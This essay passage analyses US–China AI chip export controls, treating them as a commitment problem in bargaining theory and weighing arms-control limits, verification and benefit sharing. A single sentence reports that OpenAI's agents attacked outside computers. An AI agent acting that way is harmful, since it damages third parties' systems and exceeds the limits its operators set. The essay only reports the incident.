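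The political scientist Dale Copeland adds a second way in which controls can hurt. Liberal scholars had long argued that trade prevents war by making it expensive, while realists replied that dependence on trade makes states feel vulnerable. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argues that either can happen, depending on whether the dependent state expects the trade to continue. If q is the chance that it continues, G the gain from trading and C the cost of being cut off, then the expected value of the trade is roughly

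V = qG − (1 − q)C.

If losing the trade would do a state twice as much harm as keeping it does good, V turns negative once q drops below two-thirds. The state may then turn hostile while the goods are still arriving. Japan before the Pacific War is one of Copeland's main cases, and the oil embargo against it is an extreme example of falling trade expectations.

Copeland's theory fits into Powell's model because conflict would destroy trade that both sides expect to keep. A state that already expects to lose the trade has less to lose by fighting. If conflict in the worked example destroyed 10% of the stakes instead of 20%, the largest one-period shift that a bargain could survive would fall from 0.31 to 0.16. The rival that controls had held to 0.6 would then again be rising too fast for a bargain to survive. AI chips are a small part of trade between the two countries, so the real effect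 is probably much smaller. The effect could be larger in a conflict over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, because China loses less from a war that stops the factories if it already cannot buy those chips.

### The controls since 2022

The United States announced its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking technology in October 2022. A year later, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, it tightened them to catch products Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits. It also restricted sales to the foreign operations of Chinese companies. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended licensing requirements worldwide.

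The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide rule. In April it had halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, but it allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to talks about Chinese rare-earth magnets. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip though not its best. Under the rule that followed in January 2026, officials would review each application, shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and the chips would be subject to a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

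By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that the two makers had applied to sell. These figures come from a congressional committee and were reported in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

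Sales picked up and then stopped. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to Chinese customers for the quarter ending 25 October, but said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each.

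On 16 November the Commerce Department introduced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' rental of American chips in other countries. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies from China, or some 20 other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H200s. The chips Washington had approved for China by May would have filled more than a thousand data centres of that size. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

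Congress may tighten export controls further. In early December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that lawmakers were considering new limits after a scandal that linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a company suspected of diverting chips to China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill. The four bills would make chipmakers track where their processors end up, regulate remote access, press allies to stop selling and servicing chipmaking machines for China, and give Congress more control over exports.

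### How China has responded

China began trying to depend less on American chips before the controls, setting up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014. The controls gave Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to try domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and the government has also pushed them to switch. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. China has since restricted imports of the H200 too. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, according to Financial Express, although the United States had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

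Beijing may be turning away chips that Chinese companies want because it expects the supply to be cut off again, as Copeland's theory would predict. But it may also want to guarantee customers for Huawei whatever Washington does, or be holding out for better chips. All three motives would produce the same restrictions, so the restrictions are not good evidence for any one of them.

China has also developed export controls it can use against the United States. In December 2024, it responded to wider American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump's tariffs, China added controls on seven rare earths. It expanded them in October, shortly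 after Washington extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of companies already on it. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, Washington agreed to suspend the blacklist extension for a year, and Beijing agreed to suspend its October controls for the same period. China also suspended its ban on the three metals.

When the remote-access rule came out, China's commerce ministry said it departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultations, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on metal exports, but only until 27 January 2027. A ban on sales to American military users remained in force throughout, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period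 for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### How much the controls delayed Chinese AI

Nobody can directly measure how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because we can't observe how it would have developed if China could buy all the chips it wanted. Chinese models have lagged the best American ones by a fairly steady margin since 2023, under both tighter and looser rules. The lag might have shrunk without the controls, so its steadiness does not show that they failed. Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were too small and too recent to have had much effect on Chinese models, so they don't test the controls either.

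Computing power gives a rough estimate of how long the controls delayed Chinese laboratories. The Institute for Progress figures in the earlier comparison implied that 16 times as much computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. That is four doublings, or about three months per doubling. If the controls halved the computing power available to Chinese laboratories, the delay was about three months. If they cut it to a quarter, the delay was six or seven months.

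Several things could make the true delay shorter. The Chinese laboratories earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would have bought fewer chips than the Americans even in an open market. A shortage of chips also gives them more reason to copy American models, which recovers some of the lost time. Smuggling supplies some of the missing chips. Reuters reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia earned roughly the same amount from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October.

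A delay of some months is therefore more plausible than one of several years. The controls on chipmaking machines may matter more in the long run, because they affect how soon Chinese chips can replace American ones. But a delay eases the commitment problem only if the two governments use it to reach an agreement. In the four years after October 2022, they did not agree to any limit on how powerful AI systems may become.

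### Whether the controls made Beijing readier to negotiate

The 2025 truce is the clearest evidence that China will bargain over export controls. Each government suspended restrictions that hurt the other, and both have mostly kept to the arrangement. But the bargain was about trade, with Washington relaxing its rules on chips and on blacklisted companies in return for minerals. If Washington has to keep using its leverage over chips to secure minerals, it will have less to offer in exchange for rules on AI.

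Some analysts think the November rule gave Beijing more reason to negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, said China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". She expected Beijing to work with friendlier American officials and hold back on rare earths. The extension of the metals suspension fits her reading, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Beijing wanted to keep the tariff truce, due to expire on 10 January, whatever happened to chips. A government can also negotiate hard to get restrictions lifted while refusing the AI limits they might be used to obtain.

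The new AI talks reveal less than their timing suggests. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first round took place in September 2026 as part of the regular trade consultations. At their summit later that month, Trump and Xi added the incident channel and agreed to hold another round by November. The American statement called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

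According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

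None of this would limit either country's AI capabilities, so China could accept it whether it expected to rise or to decline. It is also impossible to infer what caused the talks. In the year before September, Washington loosened the H200 rules, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, and the two governments negotiated over tariffs, while the main chip controls stayed in place. Any of these could have made talks more attractive, but it is also possible that none did.

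Earlier contacts add to the doubt. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chip controls were already in force and getting tighter. Less than three weeks after the nuclear agreement, China banned exports of the three metals to the United States in retaliation for new chip controls. The controls evidently do not stop Beijing from discussing the dangers of AI, but these talks do not show that the controls make it more willing to bargain.

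Washington has never offered to ease the controls in exchange for real limits on AI, so it is not known whether Beijing would accept such a trade. Trump has said he opposes international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. Beijing's reaction to the controls therefore cannot alone explain the lack of a wider agreement. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, also quoted by NDTV, doubts that summits will change much, because the United States has already chosen to compete with China. If other Chinese advisers agree, Beijing may assume that the controls will stay whatever it signs.

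### What a promise of relief is worth

The leader could offer to relax its controls if the rival accepted limits on AI. Since the leader could later tighten the controls again, the rival should value this offer less than a permanent relaxation. Suppose permission to buy chips is worth 1 to the rival in each period. With the worked example's discounting, permanent permission would be worth 10. If there is a one-in-four chance each period that the leader withdraws permission for good, the permission is worth about 3.1.

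Permission to buy American chips also loses value as the rival's own chips improve. If that makes American chips 30% less useful to the rival each period, permission is worth about 2.7 even if the leader never withdraws it. If the leader might also withdraw it, permission is worth about 1.9, and more than half of that comes in the first period. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a rival may want chips in its data centres before it signs anything, since a promise of later sales is much less useful to it.

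Relief could also help by making the shift in power smaller. In the case where the leader is pulling away, suppose lifting controls reduces its future chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. A bargain is then possible only if the rival believes there is less than about a 6% chance that the leader will reimpose the controls and get back to 0.8. The limit is this low because 0.6 is already close to the point where bargaining fails. If relief brought the leader's chance down to 0.5, the rival could tolerate a risk of reimposition of up to 37%.

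American policy since 2025 gives China reason to rate the risk as high. In about 19 months, the administration has blocked the H20, allowed it again, allowed the H200 and then cut off rented computing power. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. But the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the November rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed that rule on "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles". Global Times is state-run and has an interest in publishing this view, though some Americans might share it.

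Congress can make the problem worse. In 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement with the Soviet Union that promised it normal tariffs. Two years later Congress made those tariffs conditional on freer emigration, and in January 1975 Moscow cancelled the agreement. Copeland treats the loss of expected trade as one reason relations worsened again. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences for China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says that the act, together with the other bills, would turn controls into law that a future president "could not trade away over dinner".

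If Congress wrote the export controls into law, they would be more credible, because Beijing could no longer hope to wait for a more flexible president. A president's offer of relief would become less credible. But Congress could also write relief into law, with clear conditions for ending it, and China would have more reason to believe that than a promise from the White House.

### The case for keeping controls and the case for trading them

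The best case for keeping controls starts with the difficulty of taking chips back. If the United States sells China a million processors in return for a promise to limit its AI systems, China can break the promise and keep the processors. China would also have used them to catch up in the meantime, so the sale would speed up the shift in power that makes its promise hard to believe. Controls don't require a promise from China, and they give the United States more time and reduce what China can gain by waiting, as Goldstein and Salib wanted their threat to throttle China to do.

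This argument is strong if the American lead is shrinking and the government uses the extra time to negotiate. It is weaker if controls only delay China's rise. A China with its own advanced chips would eventually reach the same strength, and the United States would then have nothing left to withhold.

The best argument for offering to relax chip controls in a deal is that the offer is losing value. Beijing already turns away many of the H200s that Washington is willing to license, so an offer of older chips may win very little in return. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that keeping his company out gives Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its products. He had an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but his point about Huawei does not depend on it. If the American lead is growing, relaxing the controls would also reduce the loss that China fears. This relief would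 be worth most in a deal made soon, with some chips delivered at the start and further sales dependent on China's compliance.

Beijing might take the chips offered in a deal and carry on as before. The most valuable chips would also strengthen it most. Bessent has defended the new limits on remote access to advanced chips but sees no need for more curbs on older ones. This distinction sensibly limits the damage from a bad deal, but it leaves the United States offering mainly older chips, which China has been learning to do without.

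The choice between keeping chip controls and trading some of them for a settlement depends largely on whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. If American laboratories are right that AI will soon speed up its own development, the United States has more reason to make the trade. But a government that believed them would also expect to need a settlement less, so it might be the hardest to persuade.

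## Agreements that limit the sources of power

Export controls slow a rival without its consent. Two governments could instead agree to limit the sources of their power, as the naval powers did with battleships in 1922. Chadefaux asks why a rising side that cannot pledge its future wealth does not give up some of its future strength instead.

In the worked example, which uses illustrative figures, the bargain survives if the rising side's chance of winning a conflict stops at 0.61 instead of reaching 0.8.

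### Why a freeze works in the basic model

Chadefaux begins with a two-period version of the commitment problem. In each period, state A, which is growing stronger, proposes a division of some territory, and state B accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps all the territory for the rest of the game, and fighting costs B a fixed amount, cB. If A's chance of winning goes from p1 to p2, and B values the second period at δ times the first, Proposition 1 says that no peaceful equilibrium exists when

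p2 > [(1 + δ)/δ]p1 + [(1 − δ)/δ]cB.

If δ is 0.9 and p1 is 0.3, the bargain fails once p2 exceeds 0.63 plus one-ninth of B's cost of war. This threshold is close to the 0.61 in the worked example, although this game lasts only two periods.

In a second version, the states also divide a stock of military resources, and each state's share determines its chance of winning in the next period. Under Proposition 2, every equilibrium is then peaceful, however large the shift in power might otherwise have been. In the proof, A can always offer to divide the territory according to the current odds of winning and leave the resources where they are. B accepts because it gets at least what it would expect from a war and avoids the damage of fighting. A also does better than it would by fighting, so it never has a reason to make an offer that B would reject.

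In the worked example, this freeze would hold the rising side's chance of winning at 0.3. That side could then never get more than 24% of the benefits by force, so a permanent split would no longer need a court to enforce it.

Chadefaux concludes that shifts in power between two states cannot by themselves explain war. This is a weaker challenge to Powell than it sounds, because in Powell's model the shift has an outside cause, while in Chadefaux's Proposition 2 power changes only when both states approve a transfer. Chadefaux's model also assumes that the new distribution of power takes effect at once and lasts until the next round. The commitment problem disappears partly because neither state can cheat by rearming in between.

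A limit lasts longer if the state that accepts it would need years to undo it, as two of his historical cases show. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered troops to pull back ten kilometres along the whole German border, but General Joffre later reversed the order. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept his country's fleet at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. France went to war with Britain again in 1778, after he had left office.

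### Limits on computing power

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to these military resources. Governments could cap the number of advanced chips each country runs, or the size of the largest training run. A parity rule would set the same cap for both sides, and a joint halt would stop both from training more powerful models.

A cap on chips is harder to break quickly than a cap on training runs, because a country has to make or buy more chips and install them. A cap on training runs, like a halt, leaves the chips in place, so a government that changed its mind could resume large runs within days. To get closer to what the naval powers did when they scrapped battleships, governments would have to remove chips or use hardware that enforces the limit. Such a measure is a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of exploiting an advantage instead of just discouraging it.

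States cannot give up every source of their power, and Chadefaux lists exceptions such as morale, training, knowledge and experience. He argues, however, that these mostly multiply the effect of material strength. If power is M^α × I^(1 − α), where M is material resources, I is immaterial resources and α is the weight on M, a state can still reduce its power to any level by giving up enough of M.

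For AI, the necessary cuts could be drastic. Some estimates suggest that the computing power needed to match a given level of AI falls 16-fold a year. At that rate, a cap of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 6,000 within a year to keep the best permitted model from improving.

A cap that loosens in this way may still preserve a bargain, because the declining side cares about relative strength. If both countries work under the same cap and learn each other's methods, neither gains much on the other. But the cap would do little to prevent loss of control over AI systems, which depends on what the systems can do rather than on which country is ahead.

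Some capabilities also cannot be divided. A state cannot give up half of its first nuclear weapon, so it may have to concede either too little to satisfy its rival or so much that it becomes the weaker side. AI would have this problem if a single training run separated ordinary systems from a decisive one. The rising side in the example could then have a 0.3 or a 0.8 chance of winning, with nothing in between, and the only useful limit would be a complete halt.

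### Capability that is also income

Battleships have no commercial use, but the chips that could train a military planning system also run programming assistants and drug research. According to Chadefaux, Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied states that bargain over things like territory, which are valuable in themselves and also make their owner stronger. He found that war never occurs, because one state always keeps its demands small enough that the other would rather grant them than fight.

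Chadefaux shows that this result depends on the two states valuing the future equally. The declining side wants a large share now so that it will still be strong later. A patient rising side can agree, because its growth will make up for the loss. An impatient rising side may refuse, and if a little territory brings a lot of power, no division satisfies both states.

He expects autocratic leaders to be more patient than democratic ones, so the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. China and the United States would be such a pair if the American lead began to compound. But he calls such comparisons perilous, because nobody can easily observe how much a government values the future.

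A limit on AI also destroys some benefits instead of transferring them between the two sides. Suppose a limit in the worked example reduces what the sides have to share in every later period, and the winner of a conflict could escape the limit. Holding the rising side to 0.5 then preserves the bargain only if the limit destroys less than about 9% of later benefits. A freeze at 0.3 can preserve the bargain with losses of up to 20%, at which point the limit destroys as much as a conflict would. The bargain can also survive more doubt about whether the rising side is secretly heading for 0.8 under the tighter limit.

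| Rising side's chance of winning under the limit | Most the limit can cost, as a share of later benefits | Highest chance of cheating the bargain can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 62% |

Each column assumes that the other problem is absent. A tight limit can survive more cheating than a loose one, which needs almost perfect compliance, but it probably costs more income. A cap on the largest training runs might be fairly cheap, since companies could keep selling their existing models, but it would also limit less of a country's power than a cap on all its chips.

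France and West Germany tried to avoid this drawback in 1951, when they and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. It could monitor the industries and fine companies, so each country could keep growing while the other watched for signs of rearmament. Chadefaux counts this as a bargain over the sources of power. The case is weak evidence that monitoring alone keeps the peace, because West Germany was still under Allied occupation and had no army. The arrangement is also closer to pooled ownership of AI than to a cap on AI development.

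### Third countries and later governments

A state that disarms to reassure one rival becomes weaker against all the others. Chadefaux shows this with a game in which country B bargains with A over one territory and with C over another. C is declining, so B has to give up strength to reassure it, but then A can demand more from B. If B would lose enough to A, it prefers to fight C, even though all three countries have complete information and can bargain over power.

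The game is simple, with no alliances and no dealings between A and C. But a Chinese government considering a cap on its AI would have to think about India and Japan as well as the United States. The Washington Naval Treaty dealt with the problem of multiple rivals by including five powers. An AI treaty could also include several powers, though each new member would need to accept inspection.

Domestic politics adds another commitment problem, because a schedule of reductions reassures a rival only if later governments will follow it. This is especially difficult with a cap on computing power that has to fall every year as methods improve. Each new government would have to make further cuts, which is harder than leaving an existing treaty in place.

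### What inspectors would have to see

In these models every state can see what the others have, but real governments would have to check. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in a 2020 article, which *The Manhattan Trap* summarises, that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see enough to threaten its security.

In the worked example, the rising side can make its rival harder to satisfy by admitting inspectors. Suppose inspections show the declining side where to strike and raise its present chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8. It can then lock in 6.4 instead of 5.6, so the limit on the rising side has to fall from 0.61 to 0.5.

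In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explained why the problem is worse for some technologies. Inspectors have to look more closely when military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones, and a close look reveals more secrets when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where both problems are severe. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit a nuclear power plant and learn little about a country's other weapons, but an inspector checking an AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it.

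Vaynman and Volpe want states to make military uses of AI recognisable instead of trying to control AI in general. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry digital marks, run on distinct hardware or stay on separate networks. They point out that policy has separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets remained above ground.

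A digital mark is much weaker evidence than a silo. It identifies a marked system as military but does not show that an unmarked one is civilian, and Vaynman and Volpe think armed forces could convert civilian AI systems within hours. Their proposal also works best where the commitment problem is mild. They say the temptation to cheat would make an agreement fail if a state could keep a secret advantage for long, or if the advantage were large and quick to use.

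*The Manhattan Trap* describes AI in general as a poor candidate for arms control but makes an exception for superintelligence. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and superintelligence cannot be part of anyone's economy yet because it does not exist. The argument was more persuasive in December 2024, when Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote the paper. Companies now use their largest data centres for ordinary business as well as training, so a superintelligence project would not stand out. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that their case would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

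Proposals for verification in 2025 and 2026 combine several methods so that a cheater has to evade all of them. Satellites can find large data centres and sales records can help account for chips, while auditors and whistleblowers can report what happens inside companies. Other proposals would have chips, or devices attached to them, record how much computing they do. A developer could store sealed records of a training run, and inspectors could repeat a small sample of the run on equipment that both sides trust. If the results matched, inspectors would know the records were genuine without taking away the finished model.

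This last approach is the most promising answer to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because inspectors could learn how large a training run was but little about what the model can do. It is also the least tested, and Washington and Beijing have not yet tried any of it on each other. Governments already have satellites and customs records, but much of the chip-level equipment exists only as designs or prototypes. Records are little help with smuggled chips, and companies have already installed huge numbers of chips not built for inspection. Vaynman and Volpe left the detailed rules for their cartel to a later study.

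### Whether either side would want to cheat

An agreement could rely on much weaker verification if neither side wanted to break it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control and a concentration of power that could end American democracy. A government that believes this would prefer that nobody race, and would race only if it expected its rival to. They call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

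In the paper's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The paper's table swaps these last two payoffs, contradicting its text.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even poor verification might be enough.

That conclusion depends heavily on how bad it is to race alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to think its rival was at least 50% likely to hold back. At 10 or more, restraint would not be the better choice however much the state trusted its rival.

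In the worked example, only a strong fear of an AI disaster removes the rising side's temptation to break a limit. Suppose the limit holds that side's chance of winning to 0.5, and it receives only what it could win by force, which is worth 4. Breaking the limit would raise its chance of winning to 0.8 and its payoff to 6.4, but would risk a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. It will keep to the limit only if it thinks that risk is above 37.5%.

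Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. The American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. Confidence that China would stop could change that decision. But even if both governments sincerely wanted restraint, progress in safety research could revive the temptation to race, because one of them might decide that its engineers had solved the control problem.

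Two game-theoretic models published by RAND make the role of such beliefs clearer. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, which stands for the shared dangers of haste. A cautious country facing an accelerating one still finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

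(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If c is larger than that, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, so the countries have to coordinate on the better outcome. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and caution reduces a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 20%. Each country then accelerates unless it estimates the shared cost at more than 1.8.

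Abraham and colleagues treat B, the loser's payoff, as fixed, but in practice it would depend on how much the winner shared. If the loser expects nothing, A − B grows and a prisoner's dilemma becomes more likely. A leader whose promises nobody believes will therefore also find it harder to get others to agree to limits.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn some income from AI along the way. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. Caution can then last even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual caution brings in more income than mutual acceleration. Without that threat, caution has to bring in more income than a country could earn by accelerating alone. When the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the difference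 has to be nine times larger if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round than if the chance is one in ten.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) is more pessimistic. In Root's first game, cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The competition gets worse when he adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike or "wonder weapons" that come with AGI. Repeated play can help in the other model. The difference may arise because, as Powell points out, repeated play sustains deals only while the balance of power stays constant. Root finds that cooperation may become possible once he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, uncontrolled AI and the spread of dangerous systems.

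Abraham and colleagues find that mutual caution is stable in a single round only if both governments believe that haste is more dangerous than finishing second. Root's result depends on both governments taking the growing dangers of continued development seriously. Neither result establishes how large those dangers are. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way, whereas many Chinese companies reportedly think that rapid self-improvement is a long way off. If Washington feared rapid self-improvement and Beijing did not, an agreement would depend much more on inspection, because Beijing would still expect to gain from cheating.

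*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining mutual restraint with resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would make a limit easier to accept even if the two governments never shared the same fears. A country that could withstand its rival's next breakthrough would have less to lose if the rival cheated, and could agree to less intrusive inspections.

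## Early payments and benefits held in escrow

A leader that is pulling ahead is the rising side, and it could also pay its rival to accept the change. If it promises a share of the wealth that AI will create, most of that wealth will arrive after the leader has become much stronger, when the rival can no longer enforce the promise. A front-loaded transfer avoids this problem because the leader delivers it before power shifts.

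### Why the payment has to come early

In the worked example, which uses illustrative figures, the leader can credibly offer the rival 4.24, but the rival can lock in 5.6 by acting now. The gap of 1.36 is more than everything the two sides have to divide this period. The offer already includes all of that, so the leader has to find the money elsewhere.

Powell points out a similar limit in the model of coups, where the poor majority can't cut taxes on the rich below zero, so one period of low taxes may not be enough to keep the rich from staging a coup.

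Real governments have some resources that these models leave out. They own assets, and they can borrow from lenders who trust them more than a rival does, because a government that wants to borrow again has a reason to repay. If the leader borrowed 1.36 at the example's implied interest rate, it would owe 1.51 next period, when it could lock in 6.4.

Economic growth makes the shortfall larger. Suppose the benefits in every later period are twice as large. The rival could then lock in 10.64 by acting now, because it would be fighting over larger benefits. The leader could credibly promise twice as much from later periods, but this period's benefits would be no larger, so its best offer would rise only to 7.48. The shortfall would grow from 1.36 to 3.16, and if later benefits were ten times as large, it would be 17.56. Borrowing helps here too, provided the lenders also expect the growth.

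If the leader pays early, the rival might keep the money and attack anyway. The leader could reduce that risk by paying in instalments while power is shifting, each large enough that the rival would rather wait for it than attack. Paying a rival not to attack also gives other countries a reason to look threatening.

### What the leader could hand over

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts transfers into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. For a rival, the type of transfer matters less than whether the leader can take it back and how it affects the balance of power.

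| Transfer | Can the leader take it back? | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only if it stays within reach of the leader's banks and laws | Small at first, though it can buy chips or weapons |
| Chips in the rival's data centres | Only by force | Large |
| Shares in AI companies | Yes, by changing the law | Small, unless they carry real control |
| Guaranteed time on the leader's computers | Yes, at any time | Moderate, and the leader can restrict how the rival uses it |
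| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at any time | Small, and it may make the rival dependent |
| A copy of the model itself | No | Large, but it fades as better models appear |

Transfers that a leader can't easily take back tend to strengthen the rival most. Money is a partial exception. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may also prefer it because they can spend it on anything. But the money has to be held where the leader can't reach it. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, so a large deposit in New York would not reassure Beijing much.

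Chips could benefit the rival through both the income they earn and the strength they give it. If they held the leader's chance of winning next period to 0.7 instead of 0.8, the leader's credible offer would rise by 0.72, more than half the shortfall. However, chips that strengthened the rival immediately would also increase what it could win by attacking now. If they raised its chance of winning by 0.1 in both periods, its lock-in payoff would rise by 0.8, slightly more than the increase in the offer. Chips would therefore work best if they became useful just as the leader's advantage arrived. As with relief from export controls, if the leader wrongly believed its lead was growing, it would be speeding up a rival that was already catching up.

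Shares in AI companies have an advantage over a fixed sum because their value rises with the benefits. To cover the shortfall in the example, the rival would need shares worth about 15% of later benefits, on top of the 36% that the leader can credibly promise. If later benefits doubled, it would need about 18%. But the leader would then keep less than it could get by force, and it would control the courts and the legislature that protect the shares. So even if the rival received the shares early, their value would depend on the leader honoring them later. Shares are still probably safer than a diplomatic promise, because confiscating them would alarm every other foreign investor. The rival could also sell them before power shifted and keep the cash.

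Access to computers or models is weaker still. Dennis and colleagues count the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as an advantage of cloud computing, but it is a serious defect for a rival that wants a guarantee. They also warn that a country might come to depend on foreign AI for its economy and public services, and then have to give in if the supplier threatened to cut it off. If such dependence raised the leader's later chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.85, the shortfall in the example would grow by 0.36.

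Giving the rival a copy of the model would end the threat of a cut-off, but the rival could then easily remove the model's safeguards. Most estimates put China four to nine months behind, so even the best American model would give it only several months of progress.

### Proposals for sharing the benefits

Most published proposals for sharing the benefits of AI aim instead to help poorer countries, or to persuade countries without leading AI companies to accept international rules. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI development could exclude billions of people from its benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves poorly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) calls for the countries in a joint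 AI project to share what it produces. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats shared technology as one way to attract signatories to a safety treaty.

A poorer country that expects little from an AI race may gladly accept such an offer, because it gives up little by signing and could not have taken preventive action anyway. A nuclear-armed rival has more to give up, and most of the benefits would arrive too late to affect its decision.

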